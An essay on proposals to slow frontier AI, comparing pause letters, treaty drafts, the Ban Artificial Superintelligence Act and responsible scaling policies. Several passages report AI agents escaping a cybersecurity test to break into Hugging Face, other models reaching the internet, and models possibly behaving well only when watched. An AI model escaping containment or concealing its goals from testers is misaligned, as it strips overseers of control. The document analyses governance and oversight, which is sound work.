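# Slowing AI development: pause proposals, responsible pacing and whether either can work

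## What slowing AI development means

Slowing AI development means deliberately delaying the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence. Some proponents want governments to halt the training of the most capable models, by law or by treaty. Others want companies to continue development slowly enough for safety research to keep up, which they call pacing. Both groups aim their proposals at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

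Much of the debate depends on timelines. A timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a particular level of capability, and it means little unless that level is stated. A forecaster who gives even odds that AI will match human experts at every desk job by 2035 has a longer timeline than one who gives the same odds for 2029. People can want a longer timeline without predicting one, and someone who expects powerful AI within three years may be the most eager to delay it.

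### What drives progress

The easiest input to count is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Thirty thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and in use 40% of the time, perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in ninety days. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability, so doubling their efficiency has about the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Models also need data, including text, code, images and practice tasks. Money pays for all of this and for the researchers.

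Developers spend the compute in two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. In a 2024 interview reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this stage could take months and use tens of thousands of chips. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person or a program that checks whether code runs.

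Neither stage guarantees alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives an early example of how alignment could fail. A machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine in this example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI's leaders similarly defined superintelligence in 2023 as "AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI" (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence*, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

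AI systems now do some AI research. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that within four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and it comes in degrees. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Amodei's account of the range in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human taking part or understanding the work. Amodei calls that extreme "full RSI" and says that AI cannot yet do it but may be able to soon. AI research labor complicates efforts to slow AI development because it grows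 as the models improve.

### Where the idea came from

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined existential risks as events that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. He doubted that bans could deal with them. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. A ban that is occasionally broken is good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, he wrote, but not for a self-replicating machine that needs to escape only once. But he thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, so that vaccines, for example, come before engineered pathogens.

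The idea of delaying dangerous technology entered this literature alongside Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help with other threats, for example by shortening the time between the first destructive nanotechnology and an adequate defence.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. She said they had spent a decade and a half on the immensely ambitious project of designing a safe superhuman machine, but dismissed the idea of persuading others not to build an unsafe one because that would take too much coordination. She thought both projects deserved the same level of ambition. By slowing down AI, she meant slowing progress in general, shifting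 effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting particular kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

Part of her case was that restraint is ordinary. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, she wrote, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries have almost entirely avoided human cloning without any treaty between them. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody opposes them. Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases are evidence against the belief that economic forces make every valuable technology arrive on schedule, but they are weaker evidence that a technology can be slowed when several rich companies are already racing to build it.

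Grace also thought that coordination could be simpler than her opponents imagined. People everywhere avoid eating sand without an agreement to enforce, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If building advanced AI is bad for whoever builds it, then spreading good information could achieve much of what a treaty would. In other cases, stigma, local regulation, publication rules or limits on the supply of chips might work. Regulators wouldn't need to understand AI well either, since badly informed rules often slow things down.

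She worked hardest on the arms race objection, which says that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will win. She modelled it as a game in which two players each decide whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then added a chance that if either player builds, both lose everything. The table shows one player's average payoff.

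| Choices | No chance of destruction | 50% chance | Certain destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| You build, the other abstains | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| You abstain, the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, building is the better choice if there is no chance of destruction, and abstaining is better if destruction is certain. With these payoffs, the best move is to copy the other player when the chance of destruction is between 45% and 90%. Mutual restraint is therefore stable at 50%, for example, if both players can count on it.

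Grace made the numbers up, and she points out that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the research budget. If that loss is raised to 1,000 units, the lower end of the range falls from 45% to below 1%, so even a small risk makes mutual restraint stable. The upper end stays at 90%, because a player who abstains while the other builds still faces the full risk of destruction. The game therefore supports stopping together much more strongly than stopping alone.

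A fuller model by Grace gives some support to unilateral caution. Each player divides effort between safety and speed, and some of one side's safety work helps the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of your safety work carries over. Your best choice is to put all your effort into safety, even though this cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because the rival then wins with an AI that is halfway to safe. Grace claimed little for these models beyond showing that the right speed depends on details people had not examined. She could "go either way" on whether to intervene soon, but tentatively favored it.

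### Five questions to ask of any proposal

Grace's definition covers both a slump in investment and a worldwide prohibition, so two people can both favour slowing AI and want incompatible things. Proposals can be compared by what they limit, what triggers the limit, how long it lasts, what ends it and who enforces it. The table compares four common designs on these points: the six-month pause that an open letter asked for in March 2023; a ban that lasts until AI is proven safe; a conditional commitment, which is a promise not to take some step until named safeguards exist; and a waiting period between training a model and using it to help build the next.

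| | Six-month pause | Ban until proven safe | Conditional commitment | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it limits** | Training of models above a stated level | Development of a whole class of systems | The next step, such as training or releasing a stronger model | Use of a new model in AI research |
| **What triggers it** | A decision to begin | A law or treaty taking effect | A model reaching a capability threshold before the safeguards are ready | The end of a model's training |
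| **How long it lasts** | Six months | No fixed term, possibly for ever | As long as the safeguards are missing | A set number of days |
| **What ends it** | The calendar | Proof of safety that satisfies the authorities | Working safeguards | The calendar |
| **Who enforces it** | The companies, or governments if they refuse | States | The company itself, unless a law backs the promise | The company itself, or a regulator |

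A pause on large training runs still lets researchers improve algorithms and companies stockpile chips. This unused potential, known as an overhang, could allow AI capabilities to jump when training resumes. A waiting period only keeps a new model from contributing to research, while human engineers and older models continue working. A limit that ends after a fixed time is easy to check, but it ends even if no one has used the time well. If a limit instead lasts until safety is proven, someone has to judge the proof, and under a voluntary conditional commitment that is usually the company that wants to proceed.

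The designs also overlap. Suppose a company promises not to train a stronger model until it can protect the current one from theft. If the protection is ready in time, the promise causes no delay. If it is not, the company has to pause until it is. Anthropic came close to this in November 2026, when it moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. The delay had a fixed length, but Amodei said the company would extend it if safety and security progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says in the same sentence that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely.

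A ban until proven safe and a conditional commitment differ in their default. The ban stops work until somebody shows that it is safe to continue, while the commitment lets work continue until somebody shows that a threshold has been reached too soon. When the evidence is poor, as it often is for systems that do not exist yet, the ban therefore stops work that the commitment would allow.

By December 2026, slowing AI development had become a practical question. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, METR, which measures AI capabilities, reported that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI, according to the newspaper Business Standard. Amodei saw little sense in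 slowing down in 2023 but was calling for it by September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed him, Business Standard reported. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits. Grace had guessed, admitting she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce "a decent slow-down". Several of them now say they are convinced. So far, Anthropic has delayed one training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period, OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models for a time, and no law or treaty limits how fast companies may develop AI.

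## The case for halting frontier AI

People who want frontier AI halted argue mainly from how little anyone knows about it. Developers cannot say in advance at what level of capability humans would lose control of a system, because they find out what a model can do only after training it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants Congress to ban superintelligence, points to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to his office's September press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 agents had worked out how to reach the internet, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, described similar break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta. Meta's model had internet access because a test was misconfigured. These incidents are weak evidence that nobody can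 contain present models, but better evidence that developers do not know beforehand when a model will get out.

No one has an accepted method for showing that an AI system is safe. Tests show only how a model behaves while it is being tested, and a capable model with aims of its own would have a reason to behave well when watched. Researchers cannot yet identify a model's goals, if it has any, by examining its billions of weights. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) build much of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) on this point. They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so a system can end up with drives that nobody chose.

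Mistakes in most technologies leave survivors who can learn from them. Sanders has compared the possible scale of an AI disaster to Chernobyl, but after Chernobyl engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. If a superintelligence escaped and worked against human interests, there might be no second attempt. It would also make little difference where it was built. Aaron Scher of MIRI took the book as a core motivation for a global treaty in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

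The case for a halt doesn't depend on disaster being likely. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quoted two AI company employees who support the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Cerón Uribe's view is enough to support the argument, because people can restart a halted programme but cannot reverse extinction.

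### Driving in fog

Someone could accept all of that and still prefer slowing down to stopping. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, without knowing where the edge is. He writes that Amodei's proposal is to slow to something like 50 km/h, and objects, "You need to stop the car!" After reading Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 km/h to 85.

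He is right about the physics. A driver takes about a second to react, and in that time a car covers about 14 metres at 50 km/h and 25 metres at 90 km/h. A driver who can see only one metre ahead will therefore go over the edge at either speed.

Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation of models has a 5% chance of permanently escaping human control. Building ten generations then carries about a 40% chance of disaster, whether companies take five years or twenty. Stopping after two keeps the total at about 10%. Going slower reduces the danger only if people use the time to make each generation safer. If extra research halved the risk per generation, the total for ten would fall to about 22%, a large improvement but still more than twice the risk of stopping after two.

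How well the image of driving in fog applies to AI depends on visibility. With 50 metres of clear road in dry conditions, a car can stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 90, so slowing down would save the driver. Supporters of pacing believe that tests of dangerous capabilities give at least that much warning, and that visibility improves as research continues. Häggström believes the fog is nearly total. He had used the same image in an April 2026 talk, which he published as *The fog is thick*, with a full title adding that the precipice may be near.

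He also thinks that a company should stop even if its rivals carry on. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it. He supports SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Raising awareness matters because Grace's simplest game gave little support to stopping alone, and a company that stops in public might persuade its rivals, or a government, to stop too.

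### From a six-month pause to a treaty

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the best-known call for a pause in March 2023. The signatories of its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make any system following them safe beyond reasonable doubt.

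More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). No leading company paused, and no government stepped in. Elon Musk, who had signed it, launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. The Centre says that legislators drafted bills and eminent scientists toured the world with warnings, and then most people moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. The episode shows how little a request achieves without a means of enforcing it, but we can't infer from it how a compulsory pause would work. The letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also hard to apply, because it is hard to judge how powerful a system will be before it exists. A threshold based on the number of operations used in a training run would be easier to apply, because developers can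 calculate that number in advance.

Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big computing clusters and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wanted states to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. He thought making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could reasonably take thirty years, so a six-month pause made little sense to him except as a first step.

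The ceiling falls because a fixed limit would permit more capable systems each year as algorithms improve. If algorithms become twice as efficient every year, a training run at the limit after three years can achieve what would have taken eight times as much compute at the start.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who included the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. They set no compute threshold and named no enforcer. Such a brief statement is easier for people who disagree about methods to sign, but harder for a government to carry out. Senator Sanders's office has since quoted both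 texts in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill of his.

A month later, MIRI researchers filled in many of the missing details in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which drafts terms for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training, with thresholds set in FLOP, and would track AI chips so that they could check on one another. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The restrictions would last until AI could be developed without the dangers the agreement is meant to prevent.

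Unlike the 2023 letter, the draft also prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If someone found a way to reach a given level of ability with a tenth of the operations, a developer could build a more capable model while staying below the training limit, or use so few chips that inspectors might never find them. MIRI's researchers accept restrictions on science because a compute limit alone would gradually stop working. This has a serious drawback, since much of the affected research would be ordinary computer science, done by people with no interest in superintelligence.

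### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders's first bill on the subject, introduced in March 2026, proposed a moratorium on new data centres that would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Developers could have continued training models in existing data centres.

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). It combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on less powerful systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

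Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence before they introduced their bill. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban might have covered a product already on sale. Under the definition in the sponsors' later press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system has to exceed human performance across most domains.

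A system also counts as superintelligence if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, whatever its general ability. This criterion matches what the sponsors fear but is hard to apply because a developer may discover that a model has such capabilities only after training it. By then the developer has already broken the law and perhaps created the danger.

The temporary pause instead uses a numerical threshold, covering systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The cluster of thirty thousand chips described earlier would reach that total in about ten days. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

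Companies would also have to file plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar highlighted another prohibition, on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors intend the last of these to stop recursive self-improvement, which Casar called critical to the bill in remarks reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The deception criterion could apply much more widely, because today's chatbots can already write convincing lies.

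People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms apply to certain decision-makers and individuals who act recklessly, and that companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. The authorities could also force a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence anywhere.

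The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide reported on it, and the Los Angeles Times described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if they won both chambers in the November midterms. But unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. Even if a majority in each chamber then supported the bill, it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Some campaigners on AI risk also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured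 approach".

The table shows the main differences between the proposals. The Act has two rows because its pause and its ban end in different ways.

| Proposal | What it would stop | Duration | What would end it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open letter, March 2023** | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The calendar, with safety protocols written in the meantime | Companies, or governments if companies refused |
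| **Yudkowsky, March 2023** | Large training runs, under a ceiling that falls over time | Indefinite, perhaps decades | A way to make superhuman AI safe | States, by force if necessary |
| **Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025** | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Not specified |
| **MIRI draft, November 2025** | Training above FLOP limits, and dangerous research | Open-ended | Development can proceed without the dangers | A coalition led by the United States and China |
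| **The Act's pause, September 2026** | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Until the new department is ready | A full staff and clear rules | The department, with prison terms and forced dissolution |
| **The Act's ban, September 2026** | Superintelligence | Permanent | Repeal by a later Congress | The same department and penalties |

### Who could declare it safe to resume?

Supporters of a halt have the most difficulty explaining how it would end. They want to stop partly because nobody can show that a system is safe, and as long as that is true, there is also no way to show that resuming development is safe.

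Sanders and Casar avoid this difficulty by tying the end of their pause to a government department, which can hire staff and publish rules without learning anything new about alignment. The difficulty returns when the first company applies for approval, because officials will then need a way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. A president could also shorten the pause by staffing the department quickly and issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

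The 2025 Statement would leave the judgement to scientists, but it does not specify which scientists count or how many must agree. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for, or own shares in, the companies that want to build the next one. Under MIRI's draft, governments would presumably decide, and each might see an advantage in declaring the danger over as soon as its own laboratories were ready.

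Even an impartial judge would have trouble with the evidence, because researchers can study only models that already exist or fall below the limit during a halt. For example, one team could secretly train a harmful goal into a model and ask a second team to find it. If the second team succeeded repeatedly, that would be good evidence that people can inspect models of that size, but much weaker evidence about a system far more capable than its inspectors, which is the kind the halt is meant to prevent.

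Casar's reply is about the burden of proof. Under voluntary commitments, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and he told reporters that this "is not how this works in any other industry". A drug company has to show regulators that its product is safe enough to sell, and the difficulty of showing this does not excuse it from running trials.

Supporters can also reply that if no one can describe evidence that would make it safe to resume, a company that carries on today doesn't have that evidence either. Both sides must reason from weaker models to stronger ones. A wrong inference would delay the benefits of AI if development were halted, but might be fatal if it continued. I think this is a good answer to anyone who wants to proceed at full speed, but it doesn't establish what would end a halt. A ban that no evidence could lift is permanent, and people who would accept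 ten years without stronger AI may not accept a hundred.

Some supporters are willing to wait that long. Yudkowsky expects the work to take decades, and he and Soares suggest people might first use biotechnology to make human researchers more intelligent, to improve their chances of solving the problem. Supporters also say people would give up less in a halt than it appears, since they would keep the AI they already have. MIRI's draft preserves current safe applications, and Casar says his bill would not affect many AI systems, including those that might lead to medical breakthroughs.

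### What the public supports

The Statement's other condition, strong public support, is easier to measure. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a conditional ban with people who want a permanent one, so we can't tell from it how many would support Sanders's version. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, and few people will object to waiting for proof of safety when a question leaves out the drawbacks of waiting.

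In an earlier YouGov poll, from April 2023, 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Before asking the question, the pollsters told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter warning of profound risks to society and humanity. This introduction gave the case for a pause but not the case against it.

More recent polling shows worry about AI is growing, though not always for the reasons supporters of a halt give. The Los Angeles Times reported a 2026 survey in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. People with that concern might support a moratorium on data centres without having an opinion about superintelligence. A harder test of support would be to ask whether the United States should stop even if China continued. Sanders and Casar hear that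 objection about China more often than any other in Washington.

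## The case for stopping only when safeguards fall short

The objection that a rival will carry on applies to companies as well as countries. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield examined the company version in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. They argue that customers, courts and regulators give companies in most industries reasons to make safe products, but that those reasons are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a model is, it may harm people who never bought it, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns.

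Competition further weakens safeguards. A company that cuts its safety work can move faster and improve its chance of finishing first, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, their positions in the race stay roughly the same, but their systems are more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that all of them took care, yet each expects to do better by cutting its own safety work. They name five factors that make cooperation easier.

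| Factor | Meaning | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Each company expects the others to be careful | Openness about safety work |
| **Shared upside** | Companies gain more when all are careful | Customers who pay more for safe systems |
| **Low exposure** | A company loses less by being careful alone | A smaller prize for finishing first |
| **Low advantage** | A company gains less by being careless alone | Fines and lawsuits |
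| **Shared downside** | Companies lose more when all are careless | Customers who abandon unsafe products |

Suppose a company values the outcome at 10 if it and its only rival are both careful, 0 if it alone is careful, 8 if it alone is careless, and 4 if both are careless. Being careful is the better choice only if the company thinks its rival is more than 67% likely to be careful too. Changing any one of these payoffs by two points in favor of being careful lowers that threshold to 50%. But if being careless alone is worth 11, being careful is never the better choice, however much the company trusts its rival, unless someone changes the payoffs.

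Outside pressure seems to matter in practice. The American nuclear and chemical industries both set up schemes to police themselves, and Askell and colleagues report that the nuclear scheme has the better reputation. They suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

A promise to stop only if a particular danger appears fits this analysis fairly well. A company gives up little until then, so making the promise before its rivals do is less risky than stopping before they do. Publishing the promise also lets rivals know what to expect.

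### From a failed test to a stop

The best-known template for such promises is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which METR published in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. "Scaling" here means making AI more capable by any means, including more compute, better tools and better training methods.

A company first names a dangerous capability, such as guiding an amateur through the development of a biological weapon. It tests its models for that capability often enough to catch early warning signs. It also names the safeguards that a model with the capability would need. In this example, METR says that users must be unable to get the model's help with a weapon, and that security must be strong enough to keep criminals from stealing the weights.

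The company then stops any activity that the missing safeguard makes unsafe. If users could still get the model's help with a weapon, the company must not deploy it, even to its own staff. If thieves could steal the model's weights, the company must protect them as well as it can and build no more models capable of giving such help until its security improves.

The length of a pause depends on which safeguard is missing. METR thought that AI capable of causing human extinction, or of automating AI research, might require breakthroughs in basic safety science, and that a company might commit to pausing indefinitely until they came. A conditional commitment could therefore lead to a halt as long as the one Yudkowsky wants, but only if the tests for dangerous abilities are reliable. A company would continue development if the tests missed a dangerous ability, and would stop unnecessarily if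 they kept giving false positives. METR admitted that researchers might not manage to build tests that avoid both errors.

METR also said that a company could in some cases continue if it believed its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including campaigning hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

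### OpenAI's rule for hacking

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains commitments of this kind. Version 2 sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table simplifies the cybersecurity rules. A zero-day exploit is an attack method that uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

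| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws | Secure the model during development, add safeguards against misuse before release, and add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| **Critical** | Create working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough for this level |

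OpenAI had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. Preliminary test results for Astra, then unreleased, were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing already met the requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained on hold.

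Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed until they had met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Under a six-month pause, they would have had to wait the full six months even if the safeguards were ready in a week. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding that it might be Critical.

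The episode also exposed some problems with the method. In version 2, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model, so it wrote much of its stricter security standard in the same summer it had to meet that standard, with a valuable product waiting. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI's own leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

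Much of the slowdown began with an accident. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, before it had reached any conclusion about Astra, which played no part in the attack. The agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test, which shows that testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In September, another model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in OpenAI's network settings. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

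One of the self-improvement rule's two tests could trigger a halt too late. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If the company relied on it and waited three months to confirm the pace, it could build three generations before the halt began. The halt would be more useful if the company recognised the superhuman researcher first.

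### Stopping when a rival fails a test

A company that stops under its own policy still has to worry that other developers will continue. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a remedy in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. The developers would then study the problem, put precautions in place, and resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

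Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and companies face only public pressure to do it. In a stronger one, the companies agree beforehand on the conditions under which they will all pause. In a third, they hire the same auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, governments legally require developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

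The scheme lowers what Askell and colleagues call exposure, because a company that reports a failure does not fall behind while it fixes the problem. If the leading companies had adopted it before August 2026, OpenAI's finding about Astra might have obliged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to pause comparable work. But a company may not look hard for an ability if finding it would force the company and its competitors to stop, which is a reason to prefer the versions with an auditor or a legal duty to test. An agreement among competitors may also conflict with antitrust law.

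### Pauses done right, or risk management done wrong

By October 2023 only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy (RSP), and people who feared AI were arguing about whether to welcome it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that they should. He complained that campaigners for a pause did not say what would end it. If they had a condition in mind, he argued, it could be written into an RSP; otherwise they wanted a permanent stop, which he sympathised with but did not think realistic yet.

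Hubinger's argument depends on a distinction between testing what a model could do if it tried and testing what it would try to do. He thought careful researchers could already test abilities reliably by giving a model extra training to draw them out. Nobody knew how to test its intentions. Early policies would therefore rely on showing that models were too weak to take over, and would openly leave unspecified the evidence needed to clear a stronger model. Governments would turn the policies into law. If companies then built models that might be able to take over, they would have to stop until researchers understood the models' inner workings well enough to specify that evidence.

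He also thought a conditional rule would be easier to pass. Companies and governments give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, and people who doubt that AI will become dangerous can accept a rule they never expect to bind them.

Holden Karnofsky made a similar case for a broad coalition, though he wanted something stronger. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 90% chance of a world run by misaligned AI if companies built transformative AI soon on roughly their current path. He thought the world would pause immediately if everyone agreed with him. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

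Karnofsky's doubts were about a partial pause, which might lead researchers to move to countries without one or, if it banned large training runs, create an overhang. He thought a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, but that one imposed by executive orders, with spotty enforcement and a good chance of reversal by the next president, would be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement. He liked RSPs as a way for people who disagreed about the danger to agree that some evidence would justify stopping, and to try out rules that governments could later make stricter.

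Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind RSPs, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that very good RSPs could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold. He expected clear signs of dangerous abilities to appear before a catastrophe. He wrote that a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause that included chip production would reduce the risk further, but had large drawbacks and was politically unlikely. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone might help or harm. He also acknowledged that if the risk of extinction started at 10%, a tenfold cut would still leave a 1% chance, and he thought people could reasonably object to calling that responsible.

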